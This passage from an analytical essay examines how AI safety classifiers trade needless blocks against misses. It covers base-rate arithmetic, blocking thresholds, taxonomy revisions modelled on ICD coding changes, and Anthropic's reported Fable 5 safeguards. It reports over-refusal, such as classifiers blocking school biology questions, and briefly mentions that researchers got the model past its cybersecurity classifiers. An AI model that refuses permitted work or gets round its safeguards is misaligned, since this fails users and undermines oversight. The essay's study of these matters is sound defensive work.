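| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. That is about 111 harmless requests flagged for each harmful one, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right, is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%.

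The general formula comes from the "Flagged" row. If p is the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then harmful requests with a flag make up Se × p of the traffic, and harmless requests with a flag make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). Therefore

PPV = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

On a test set where half the requests are harmful, the same classifier has a PPV of 98.9%. Its F1 is 0.94 on that test set and 0.02 on the chatbot's traffic.

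A flag is still strong evidence that a request is harmful, but harmful requests are so rare that a flagged one is almost certainly harmless. Before the classifier reads a request, the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by Se / (1 − Sp), which is 90 here, and raises them to about 1 to 111.

Perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Raising specificity to 99.9% instead would bring the PPV to 8.3%, and specificity would have to reach about 99.991% for half of the flags to be right. On English benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, about 1 in 480 flags would be right in this example.

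Rare diagnoses such as paralysis cause the same problem in hospital data, but an auditor can correct a wrong code later, while a chatbot's user gets a mistaken refusal immediately.

Developers can make it more likely that a flagged request is harmful by using two classifiers in a row. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Fable 5.1 describes such a system for cybersecurity. A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the main model computes internally, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block.

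Suppose a probe sends 20,000 of the million requests to a second classifier, including 99 of the 100 harmful ones. Prevalence among these is 0.5%, about 50 times the original rate. If the second classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would flag 89 harmful requests and 199 harmless ones, so 31% of its flags would be right. But the harmless requests that reach it already looked suspicious to the probe. If its specificity on those were only 90%, it would flag 1,990 of them, and 4% of its flags would be right.

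### How many requests are really harmful?

A company that counted flags to find out how much misuse it faces would get 10,089 in the example, about a hundred times the true figure. If it knows its classifier's error rates, it can correct the count. The flagged share of traffic, q, is

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, q is 0.010089, so the estimate is (0.010089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.0001, or 100 requests in a million, which is the true number.

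The correction works here only because the specificity is exactly right. If the company believed it was 99.1% instead of 99%, the estimate would be

(0.010089 + 0.991 − 1) / 0.891 = 0.00122

or 1,222 harmful requests, about twelve times too many. If it believed the specificity was 98.9%, the estimate would be about minus 1,025. A mistake about sensitivity does much less damage. Believing it to be 80% instead of 90% gives 113.

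This happens because nearly all of the flags are false. The formula subtracts the expected false flags from the total, and the harmful requests are the small remainder. An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity changes the expected number of false flags by about 1,000, which is ten times the number of harmful requests.

Few companies could measure specificity that precisely. A test on 10,000 harmless requests gives a standard error of

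√(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000) = 0.001

or 0.1 percentage points, so the mistake above would be quite ordinary. To reduce the standard error of the prevalence estimate to 100 requests per million, which is still as large as the true value, the company would need about 1.25 million harmless requests. The labels would also have to be almost perfect, which seems out of reach for borderline requests, given how often trained annotators disagree.

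Reviewing the flags by hand is more practical. Reviewers who read all 10,089 would find the 90 harmful ones, which would set a minimum for the total number of harmful requests. The misses are harder to find. Only 10 of the 989,911 passed requests are harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none of them. But finding none in 10,000 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, there would be about 297 missed requests, and sensitivity would be only 23%. Developers therefore usually measure sensitivity on a collection of known harmful examples and have to hope that real attempts look similar.

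### When does a wrong category matter?

A category error affects a chatbot's user only if it changes what the chatbot does, just as a wrong diagnosis code affects payment only if it changes the DRG.

The table gives made-up penalties for a chatbot with four categories. One unit is the annoyance of reading one unnecessary disclaimer, and the last column is calculated below.

| Category | Action | Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of failing to act | Act if the probability exceeds |
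|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Answer, and suggest asking a pharmacist | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Self-harm | Give no figures, offer a crisis line | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Violent crime | Refuse | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Biological weapons | Pass to a weaker model | 5 | 49,995 | 0.01% |

Suppose the chatbot also refuses requests about fraud. One classifier's only errors are confusing fraud with violent crime in 100 of 1,000 requests. Its accuracy is 90%, but users notice no difference because the chatbot refuses both. Another classifier is 99% accurate, but its ten errors are all self-harm requests that it labels as medical advice. Each of these errors has a weight of 990, for a total of 9,900. Even when published tests include confusion matrices, a reader would rank these two classifiers in the wrong order without also knowing what the chatbot does for each category and how much weight each error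 has.

### Where to set the blocking threshold

The same costs determine how sure a classifier should be before it blocks something. Let P be the probability that a particular request is harmful, B the cost of one needless block and M the cost of one miss. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − P) × B, and letting it through has an expected cost of P × M. Blocking is cheaper when

P × M > (1 − P) × B

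which is the same as

P > B / (B + M)

For self-harm in the table, that is 10 / (10 + 990), or 1%. Since M is so much larger than B, the chatbot should withhold the figures even when 98% of the people who ask are harmless.

This formula applies even to the nurse's question about warfarin. If 5 in every 1,000 people who sent that message wanted to harm themselves, P would be 0.5% and the chatbot should answer. If 20 did, P would be 2% and it should not. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the messages are identical. The developer would have to estimate how many senders want to harm themselves and justify how it weighs wrongly answering against wrongly refusing.

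In the million-request example, blocking every flagged request is worthwhile if one miss does more harm than 111 needless blocks. That figure is an average over all flags, but a developer considering a stricter threshold should look only at the flags it would add. Suppose a stricter setting raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% and lowers specificity from 99% to 97%. It catches 5 more harmful requests and blocks 19,998 more harmless ones, or about 4,000 for each additional catch. The average over all flags would be only 316, which makes the change look much better than it is.

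A classifier's score is not usually the P in this formula, because it may not be calibrated. Even a score calibrated on a dataset where half the requests are harmful is far too high for real traffic. On that dataset, a score of 80% means the odds that a request is harmful are 4 to 1. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9,999, a probability of 0.04%. To block requests whose true probability of being harmful is above 1%, a developer would have to set the threshold on that score at about 99%.

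Passing requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, also affects the threshold, because a user loses less by getting an answer from a slightly worse model than by being refused. If a user lost 20 units from a refusal on a biology question and 5 from a weaker answer, the threshold would fall from 0.04% to 0.01%, so a developer with a good fallback has reason to flag more. But M also shrinks if the weaker model, or any other available tool, would give the harmful help anyway.

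### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set low thresholds for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the visible classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's output to train a competing one). Flagged requests in all three areas went to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a classifier that confused two areas would not have changed which model answered. Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5, so confusing biology with another area can change which model answers.

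Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the low threshold for blocking a "safety margin". Anthropic accepts that the classifiers will block some benign or low-risk requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. A request passes only if it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the four categories that its classifiers try to distinguish and the action it intends for each.

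| Category | Examples | Intended action on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block "a large fraction" as safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow |

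A classifier can confuse the two highest-risk categories without consequences, because both lead to the same action. Errors between high-risk and low-risk dual use matter most. Anthropic says it is not very worried about low-risk requests themselves, but it blocks some of them because a classifier that let them all through would also let through some high-risk ones.

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government placed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that its classifiers were supposed to keep it from looking for. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so by its account the request was within the safety margin and the miss did little harm. Anthropic still lost nearly three weeks of sales. A developer's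 M therefore includes the reactions of governments and customers as well as the damage an attacker could do, which lowers the threshold.

When Fable 5 came back on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

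### How many users did the classifiers affect?

Anthropic's launch post says the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes this as about 5% of a user's queries, which would be a much higher rate. If a session contained 20 requests and each was equally likely to trigger a classifier, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

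The classifiers would block some people constantly and others never. An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 questions from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

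The overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on how many biology-related subjects the tester chose. The classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology, which the tester emphasises, but a difference of four questions out of 15 could easily be chance. The test does show that the classifiers blocked most or all school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes.

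The giraffe question has practically no chance of helping anyone build a weapon, so no plausible harm from failing to block a dangerous request would justify blocking this question on its own. The block makes sense only if the classifier couldn't tell such questions from dangerous ones and Anthropic had to treat them as a group. Anthropic also intended to block almost all biology queries at launch, so the block followed its policy at the time. A study that counts the block as a false positive is measuring the policy as much as the classifier.

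Mowshowitz calls the safeguards overeager and wants Anthropic to cut the flagging rate from 5% to 1% and then to 0.1%, because the vast majority of requests are not malicious. The arithmetic supports this, since the share of flags that are correct cannot exceed the prevalence of harmful sessions divided by the flagging rate. If 1 session in 10,000 were harmful, at most 0.2% of flags could be correct at a flagging rate of 5%, 1% at a rate of 1%, and 10% at a rate of 0.1%. But Mowshowitz also defends the launch, arguing that the realistic alternative was to use Opus all the time. Compared with that, a needless switch to Opus in 5% of sessions leaves the user no worse off. Anthropic makes a similar argument about biology, where it says more precise classifiers would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

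That defence doesn't cover the safeguard on requests about building AI, which Anthropic at first hid from users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a "huge outcry" over the policy, which Anthropic had disclosed only in the model's system card. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison, a programmer, would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category entirely. Hiding a safeguard also hides its errors, because users can't report false positives they don't notice.

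### What did the biology revision change?

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules it learns from, to describe benign uses in detail. It consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and give more support to clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

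Anthropic says the revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* instead reported that the classifier triggers 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) shortened this to 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions.

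The difference between Anthropic's two descriptions could be large. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks before the change, 800 on elementary questions and 200 on research. If 85% of the elementary ones disappeared and the research ones stayed, 320 would remain, an overall cut of 68%. Both descriptions can be accurate only if almost all the original fallbacks were on elementary questions, or if fallbacks on research questions fell by as much. Elementary questions quite possibly dominated, since the launch classifier apparently blocked nearly all school biology and far more people ask about symptoms than about molecular design.

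If the 85% does apply to all biology fallbacks, and the new classifier misses no more than the old one, then at least 85% of the launch fallbacks were on material Anthropic no longer sees a need to block. But when harm is rare, most flags would still be wrong even after an 85% cut in flags. In the million-request example, the cut would reduce 10,089 flags to 1,513. If the remaining flags included all 90 correct ones, the PPV would rise from 0.9% to 6%.

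The reduction also doesn't measure misses. A classifier that discarded 85% of its flags at random would achieve the same reduction, but it would catch only 13 or 14 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 90. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and research-level content, but it doesn't give a rate. The more detailed rules could plausibly have improved accuracy, but without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from a higher threshold for flagging.

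Anthropic changed its cybersecurity classifiers in September, with Fable 5.1. It expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of this reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. Blocking such a search used to be correct but would now be a false positive, so the reduction alone doesn't measure the change in the classifiers' accuracy.

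The system card for Fable 5.1 also says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, yet expects fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because the card defines a false positive as a block on something the classifier is not meant to block, which leaves out harmless requests that fall within the margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* counts those requests as false positives. Under the card's definition, a wider margin could block more harmless requests while reported false positives fell. The number of blocks on defensive work did fall, although Fable 5.1 still blocked more of it than Opus 5 did.

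By September, according to Anthropic, false positive rates were lowest in biology, distillation and frontier model development. Cybersecurity is not on that list, although biology caused the most blocks in the exam-question test at launch. The revision probably explains part of the change. The security questions in the exam test also asked about concepts and involved no code, so they may have missed the requests that the cyber classifiers flag most often.

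### What did Anthropic publish about missed requests?

Anthropic has published much less about misses, and most of it concerns cybersecurity. At launch, it reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the single-message requests for harmful help with cyberattacks sent by an outside partner. The launch post omits the number of requests. If there were 100, the true miss rate could still be up to 3%. The figure of over 99% from the July redeployment applies only to one known technique.

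The Fable 5.1 system card comes closest to giving a sensitivity figure. Anthropic measured the classifiers' recall, or sensitivity, on harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk categories. The card reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they flagged essentially all the examples. This is good evidence that they recognise the kinds of misuse Anthropic has thought of. But a perfect score doesn't show how a classifier would do on harder cases, and the classifiers that Mo and colleagues tested did much worse on datasets they had not been trained on.

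Anthropic also tested the classifiers on real traffic about finding vulnerabilities. It collected that traffic with its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. The sample excludes any requests the probes missed, so the test can't show how many there were. A hospital audit has the same limit if it checks only patients who already have a code for a disease, because it can find false codes but not patients whose disease was never coded.

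None of this shows that the classifiers miss many harmful requests. Rare events are hard to count, as the sample of 10,000 passed requests showed, and Anthropic has other defences behind its classifiers, including later analysis of patterns of misuse. But users notice needless blocks and complain, while misses mostly go unnoticed. A company that responds to complaints will therefore tend to loosen its thresholds unless it measures misses just as carefully.

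### What applies to Fable 5.2?

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 still has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that the fallbacks in most Claude applications are still Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Professionals whose work the safeguards disrupt can apply for verified access.

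The page says that the safeguards reroute "many queries" in these fields but gives no trigger rate, and the earlier percentages don't provide one. The figure of less than 5% of sessions describes Fable 5 in June, before Anthropic changed the cybersecurity and biology classifiers. The 85% and 60% reductions compare later classifiers with earlier ones on Fable 5. Applying them to the 5% would not give a rate for Fable 5.2, because Anthropic has not said how much of that 5% came from each category.

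## What happens when the categories are revised?

The 60% drop in cyber interventions that Anthropic expected with Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret because the company changed its policy and its classifiers together. Health statisticians face the same problem whenever a new version of the ICD appears. They solve it by labeling one set of records under both versions and comparing the counts. Developers of request classifiers also revise their categories, but published comparisons of this kind seem rare.

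### Why taxonomies change

Countries have revised the ICD about once a decade since 1900. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) say in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* that the main reason is to keep up with medical knowledge. Some changes split one category into several. For causes of death, the ninth revision had one code for a heart attack, while the tenth has six for different parts of the heart.

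Harm taxonomies change for similar reasons. Meta added a category for code interpreter abuse to Llama Guard after chatbots gained tools for running programs. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for the Singapore government whose taxonomy is richer than its predecessor's and includes severity levels, which let developers treat a discriminatory remark differently from a call for violence. In health care, Medicare's V28 revision changed which diagnoses count towards a risk score.

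A revision can make old labels unusable. If "violence and hate" is split into two categories, for example, a text with the old label could belong to either. Coders and classifiers that learned the old boundaries need retraining. Counts from before and after the revision are also not directly comparable, because a count can rise or fall on the day the categories change even if nothing else does.

How much a revision disrupts comparisons over time depends on what it changes. If it splits one category into two, a statistician can add the two counts together and continue the old series. This doesn't work if it regroups cases by a different feature. The ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases sorted transport accidents by type of vehicle, but the tenth sorts them by the injured person, such as a pedestrian or a cyclist, so adding the new categories together can't reproduce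 the old ones.

### The American switch in October 2015

American hospitals and doctors switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, the American versions of the ninth and tenth revisions of the ICD, in October 2015. The number of diagnosis codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486. CMS and NCHS published official crosswalks, tables that map one taxonomy's categories to another's. These General Equivalence Mappings run in both directions and mark approximate matches. Only 5% of the old codes have a one-to-one equivalent, so most matches are approximate or one-to-many.

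*Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) measured how the switch to new codes in October 2015 affected trends in diagnosis rates. The study used insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, covering more than 18 million people under 65 in every month. In the first month of the switch, 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes. For each category, the researchers fitted a line to the monthly rates and allowed it to jump at the switch. The nation's health doesn't change overnight, so a large jump is almost certainly an effect of the coding.

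They did this for three systems that group the codes into larger categories.

| System | Number of categories | Categories that jumped by 20% or more |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system | 19 | 0 |
| HHS categories, used to adjust payments to insurers | 127 | 20 (16%) |
| Clinical categories from a federal research agency | 282 | 46 (16%) |

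Diagnosis rates for the broad chapters barely changed, but diagnoses moved between categories within them. In the HHS system, the rate of diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92%, while the rate of diabetes without complications fell by 19%. The second category was much larger, so the changes involved similar numbers of people, about 25 more per 10,000 with complications and 22 fewer without. Ellis and colleagues traced the change to new codes that link another condition to diabetes. Under the old version, a doctor could record diabetes and low blood sugar separately, and the patient would not necessarily count as having a complication. The new version has one code for the combination.

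Some of the jumps came from the crosswalks rather than the coders. Recorded heart attacks rose by 132% in the HHS system but hardly changed in the research agency's. In 2015, the people who maintained the HHS system had started counting a type of heart attack that the research agency already counted. Two reasonable crosswalks can therefore produce very different trends from the same codes.

Some effects also continued after the switch. Over the next 26 months, recorded diabetes with chronic complications rose by a further 24% of its pre-switch level. Doctors and coders may still have been learning the new codes. If so, a single correction for October 2015 would miss part of the change.

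*Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* covers adults aged 19 to 44 in 12 states. The measured rates of hospital stays for brain injuries, unintentional injuries and firearm injuries all rose significantly after the transition. A reader who didn't know about the switch could easily take the firearm figures as evidence that more people were being shot.

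### Does a new version make coding more accurate?

A break in a trend doesn't show which version is more accurate. To find out, Quan, Li and colleagues (2008) reviewed 4,008 randomly selected charts from four teaching hospitals in Alberta and checked the hospitals' ICD-10 codes for 32 conditions. They had the same charts recoded in ICD-9-CM so that differences between patients or doctors' notes couldn't affect the comparison. The codes under-reported 31 of the conditions, and the two versions performed similarly.

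*ICD-10 coding algorithms for defining comorbidities of acute myocardial infarction* found that sensitivity for nine conditions that can accompany a heart attack depended far more on the condition than on the ICD version. It ranged from 7.1% to 100% under both versions. This fits the evidence that many coding errors start in the conversation with the patient or in the record, since adding codes doesn't help when nobody wrote the diagnosis down.

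These results are compatible with the jumps in the American data. The Canadian researchers asked whether the codes captured a whole condition, such as heart failure, and could choose a suitable set of codes from each version. A version change disrupts narrower categories with fixed definitions more. Canadian hospitals had also adopted ICD-10 only recently, so their coders may have become more accurate with practice.

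The 11th revision changes both the number of codes and how they work. A coder can start with a stem code for the main condition and add other codes to describe its cause or circumstances. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a pilot in China in which 56 hospitals coded more than 3.7 million diagnoses this way. The accuracy figures come from an exam of 25 short cases that coders took after a two-day online course. The researchers analysed the answers of one randomly chosen coder from each of 58 hospitals.

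| Cases | Entire code correct | Stem code correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 82.9% | 92.2% |
| 7 that needed no combined codes | 91.4% | 93.7% |
| 18 that needed combined codes | 79.1% | 91.6% |

The coders identified the main condition almost equally well in both groups of cases. Most of the drop in accuracy was in the attached details, where about two-thirds of the errors were omissions. In the hardest published example, a patient had lost hearing from a normal dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. A complete code had to include the harm, the drug and how the drug caused the harm. Of the 58 coders, 47 got the harm right, but 17 of those left out or misidentified one of the other parts, so only 52% got the whole code right.

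A harm taxonomy could use the same structure. The nurse's question about warfarin could have one label for its topic, a drug overdose, and another for its intent, which is unstated. This would describe the message better than a choice between self-harm and medical advice. But judging by the exam results, labellers would probably make more mistakes with every part they had to add. We can't tell whether the 11th revision is harder to use than the 10th, because the coders didn't take the same exam in both. Accuracy on real records could also be lower, since these were leading hospitals and the cases were short.

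### How comparability ratios work

Statisticians use a comparability ratio to connect counts from before and after a revision. They classify the same records under both versions and divide the new count by the old one:

C = (number in the category under the new version) / (number in the category under the old version)

The United States began to classify deaths under the tenth revision in 1999. To prepare for the break, Anderson and colleagues took about 1.85 million death certificates from 1996, which already had codes from the ninth revision, and classified them again under the tenth. Septicaemia was the underlying cause of 17,791 of these deaths under the old version and 21,258 under the new one, so

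C = 21,258 / 17,791 = 1.195

For viral hepatitis, the ratio was 0.834.

To compare the years on either side of a revision, a statistician multiplies the earlier count by the comparability ratio. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* gives the example of the state's 317 septicaemia deaths in 1998, which become about 377 when multiplied by 1.19. If the state had recorded 370 deaths in 1999, the raw figures would show a 17% increase, but the adjusted figures would show a slight fall.

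A ratio close to 1 can still mean that many cases moved when the category is large. The ratio for heart disease was 0.986, but that meant 8,841 fewer deaths in the sample were classified as heart disease under the tenth revision. The main reason was a rule change that had coders treat cardiac arrest as too vague to be the underlying cause if the certificate gives something more informative. A developer could cause a similar shift without editing any category, for example by changing which label takes priority when a request has two.

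The ratio also measures only the net change. If 100 deaths leave a category and 100 others enter it, the ratio is 1, although some of the people in the category have changed. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used nearly 2.3 million deaths coded in both versions to estimate each category's sensitivity, which ranged from 0.26 to 1.00. Researchers studying which people died of a particular cause need figures like these as well as the ratio.

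### A comparability ratio for a harm category

The same method works for requests. Suppose a developer revises its definition of self-harm and labels 1,000 requests under both versions. If 50 fall in the category under the old version and 65 under the new one, the ratio is 1.3. Suppose also that the chatbot had 2,000 self-harm requests in the month before the revision and 2,500 in the month after. The raw count rose by 25%, but the adjusted count for the first month is 2,000 × 1.3 = 2,600, so such requests fell by about 4%.

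The ratio is less certain than it looks, and the uncertainty depends on how far the two versions overlap. If the new version keeps all 50 requests and adds 15, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(15 / (50 × 65)) = 0.068

which gives a 95% range of about 1.1 to 1.5. The new version might instead drop 40 of the original requests and add 55 others. The ratio would still be 1.3, but 95 requests would have changed category. The standard error would be

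√(95 / (50 × 65)) = 0.171

and the range would be about 0.9 to 1.8, too wide to show whether the category had grown at all. A developer should therefore publish the number of requests that moved each way, as well as the ratio.

One ratio may not suit every group of users. The CDC, the American public health agency, warns against applying the national ratios to figures for a particular age, race or sex, because causes of death differ between these groups. Similarly, a ratio measured on English conversations might be wrong for conversations in Tamil or with a coding tool.

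Rare categories are difficult too. Anderson and colleagues left out some rare causes of death because their software had rejected many of the records and people had not yet coded them by hand. If only 1 request in 10,000 belongs to a category, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. But developers have an advantage over statisticians because they can run the old and new classifiers on a full day's traffic and have people review only the requests on which the two disagree.

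That review is important because the ratio compares labels and doesn't measure harm. A ratio of 1.3 might mean only that the new version produces more false alarms.

### How Llama Guard changed between versions

Llama Guard shows how quickly a harm taxonomy can change. According to Meta's model cards, the first version had six categories in 2023, the second had 11 and the third had 14. With the second version, Meta adopted the MLCommons hazards, splitting violence and hate into two categories and moving illegal drugs from their own category into non-violent crime.

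The third version also changed the meaning of some codes. Meta inserted defamation as S5 and moved the later categories down, so S11 meant sexual content in version 2 and suicide and self-harm in version 3. If a developer had upgraded without updating its rule table, someone asking about suicide would have received the response meant for sexual content. Anyone counting S11 labels in old logs has to know which version produced them.

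Kang and colleagues compared all four versions of Llama Guard on examples based on Instagram's rules, which cover 23 categories. The average F1 score rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. The gains were largest for risks that the first version had barely recognised, such as misinformation, whose score rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But the score for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in version 3 and fell to 0.734 in version 4. Kang and colleagues conclude that newer models cover more risks without necessarily improving on common ones.

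Versions 3 and 4 use the same list of categories, so new categories can't explain the small fall in hate speech. Version 4 does use a different underlying model, which also accepts images. A new model can therefore break a trend even when the categories stay the same, so a developer needs a comparability ratio for every upgrade.

The evidence for wider coverage is also weaker outside social media. Meta owns Instagram, and Instagram's rules are close to Meta's own taxonomy. The table compares F1 scores (%) for versions 2 and 4 in other parts of the benchmark.

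| Test material | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media messaging | 49.7 | 62.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| Finance | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Law | 62.2 | 56.6 |
| Code generation | 51.0 | 39.0 |
| Education | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 64.4 | 6.0 |

Version 4 is better on all the social media material and worse in every other field that Kang and colleagues tested. A bank that upgraded because of version 4's better average on Instagram's rules could have ended up with a worse classifier.

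### A crosswalk between companies

Anyone who compares classifiers from different companies needs a crosswalk between their taxonomies, which weren't designed to match. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) made one for RabakBench, a test in Singapore's local English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They matched the categories of commercial and open classifiers to six harms: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct.

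Few of the matches are exact. OpenAI's "harassment" corresponds to insults, but its "harassment/threatening" corresponds to violence. Qwen3Guard's category for unethical acts covers parts of hate, insults and misconduct, so the label doesn't show which of the three is present. The crosswalk lists no self-harm equivalent for Amazon's and Google's products. Several of Llama Guard's categories, including specialized advice and privacy, have no equivalent among the six harms, and the researchers excluded them.

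Because of these exclusions, RabakBench would count the warfarin question as safe if Llama Guard flagged it only as specialized advice. It would count the question as unsafe if Llama Guard flagged it as self-harm.

Chua and colleagues acknowledge that such a mapping can't be precise. They mainly compare safe/unsafe verdicts, which depend less on the exact category boundaries. Qwen3Guard had an average F1 of 82.3% on these verdicts and gpt-oss-safeguard 81.7%, compared with 63.6% for Llama Guard 4. The comparison is not quite even, because gpt-oss-safeguard was given the benchmark's own definitions while the others relied on the mapping. The researchers also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe.

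That choice probably helped Qwen3Guard, since 76.6% of the examples are unsafe. A classifier that flagged everything would have a precision of 76.6%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 86.7%, which is higher than any real classifier's average. Each flag that the crosswalk discards is therefore likely to lower a classifier's score. Part of Llama Guard's low score may come from the mapping, although RabakBench doesn't show how much.

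### Does reading the policy at run time solve the problem?

Classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard avoid a fixed taxonomy by reading the policy along with each message. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) presents a much smaller classifier of this kind, with 3 billion parameters. The classifier takes a text and a question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and returns a score based on the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no".

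This format makes old labels more useful because a label from any dataset can become the answer to a question about that dataset's own category. Developers can therefore train on many datasets without converting their labels to one taxonomy. Shieldstral's training set contains about 54 million examples, most of them from public datasets.

Calvi and colleagues also tested the classifier on categories it had not seen. They made a training taxonomy with 73 narrow categories and a test taxonomy with 52, and no narrow category in one exactly matches one in the other. For example, the training taxonomy divides hate and harassment into 15 categories and the test taxonomy into four. Each test question comes with a text that fits the category and another that fits only a neighbouring one, so the classifier can't pass by detecting harm in general. For a question about physical violence, the second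 text might describe a kidnapping.

Training on public data alone gave an F1 of 61.1% on a validation set built with this taxonomy. That is worse than always answering "yes", which would have scored 76.7% because about 62% of the correct answers were "yes". Adding artificial examples of neighbouring categories raised the F1 to 84.4%, so these examples did help the classifier distinguish unfamiliar categories. On the final test set, the finished version of Shieldstral reached 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard reached 94.1%.

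This is good evidence that a classifier can follow new definitions without retraining, but the test examples are easier to classify than real messages. Language models wrote each example to fit one narrow category, and another model removed any that didn't clearly match their label. Real messages often fit two categories, and in SafePyramid even strong models had trouble with policies that had many exceptions.

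Even when a classifier reads the policy at run time, its counts from before and after a revision aren't comparable. Suppose a hospital has been counting questions about dangerous doses as self-harm and starts counting most of them as medical advice. The nurse's question changes category that day, along with every similar one. The self-harm count falls even if the classifier applies both definitions perfectly, and a manager who sees only the monthly totals might think that staff were in less distress.

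The problem could even become worse, because an edit that takes five minutes invites more edits. To compare counts across three revisions, a developer has to multiply three comparability ratios, and their errors accumulate. If each ratio has a standard error of 0.068 on the logarithmic scale, as in the better case above, the product has one of

0.068 × √3 = 0.118

or about 12%.

The flexibility does make the remedy easier to apply. A developer can run the old and new policies on the same messages with the same model, so changes in the model don't affect the comparison. Anthropic could use a similar test to explain its 60% reduction. Reviewers could take requests that only the old classifier blocked and check which blocks the old policy required. The required blocks disappeared because the policy changed or because the new classifier misses more. The rest were mistakes that the new classifier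 no longer makes.

A developer that has kept the original messages can also relabel last year's traffic under this year's policy, which gives one consistent series without any ratio. Hospitals could in principle do the same with old charts, but trained people would have to read millions of them. A developer that deletes messages for privacy and keeps only the labels can't relabel, so it has to measure the overlap between the two policies while it still has messages to label under both.

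## How far do clinical codes move when payment depends on them?

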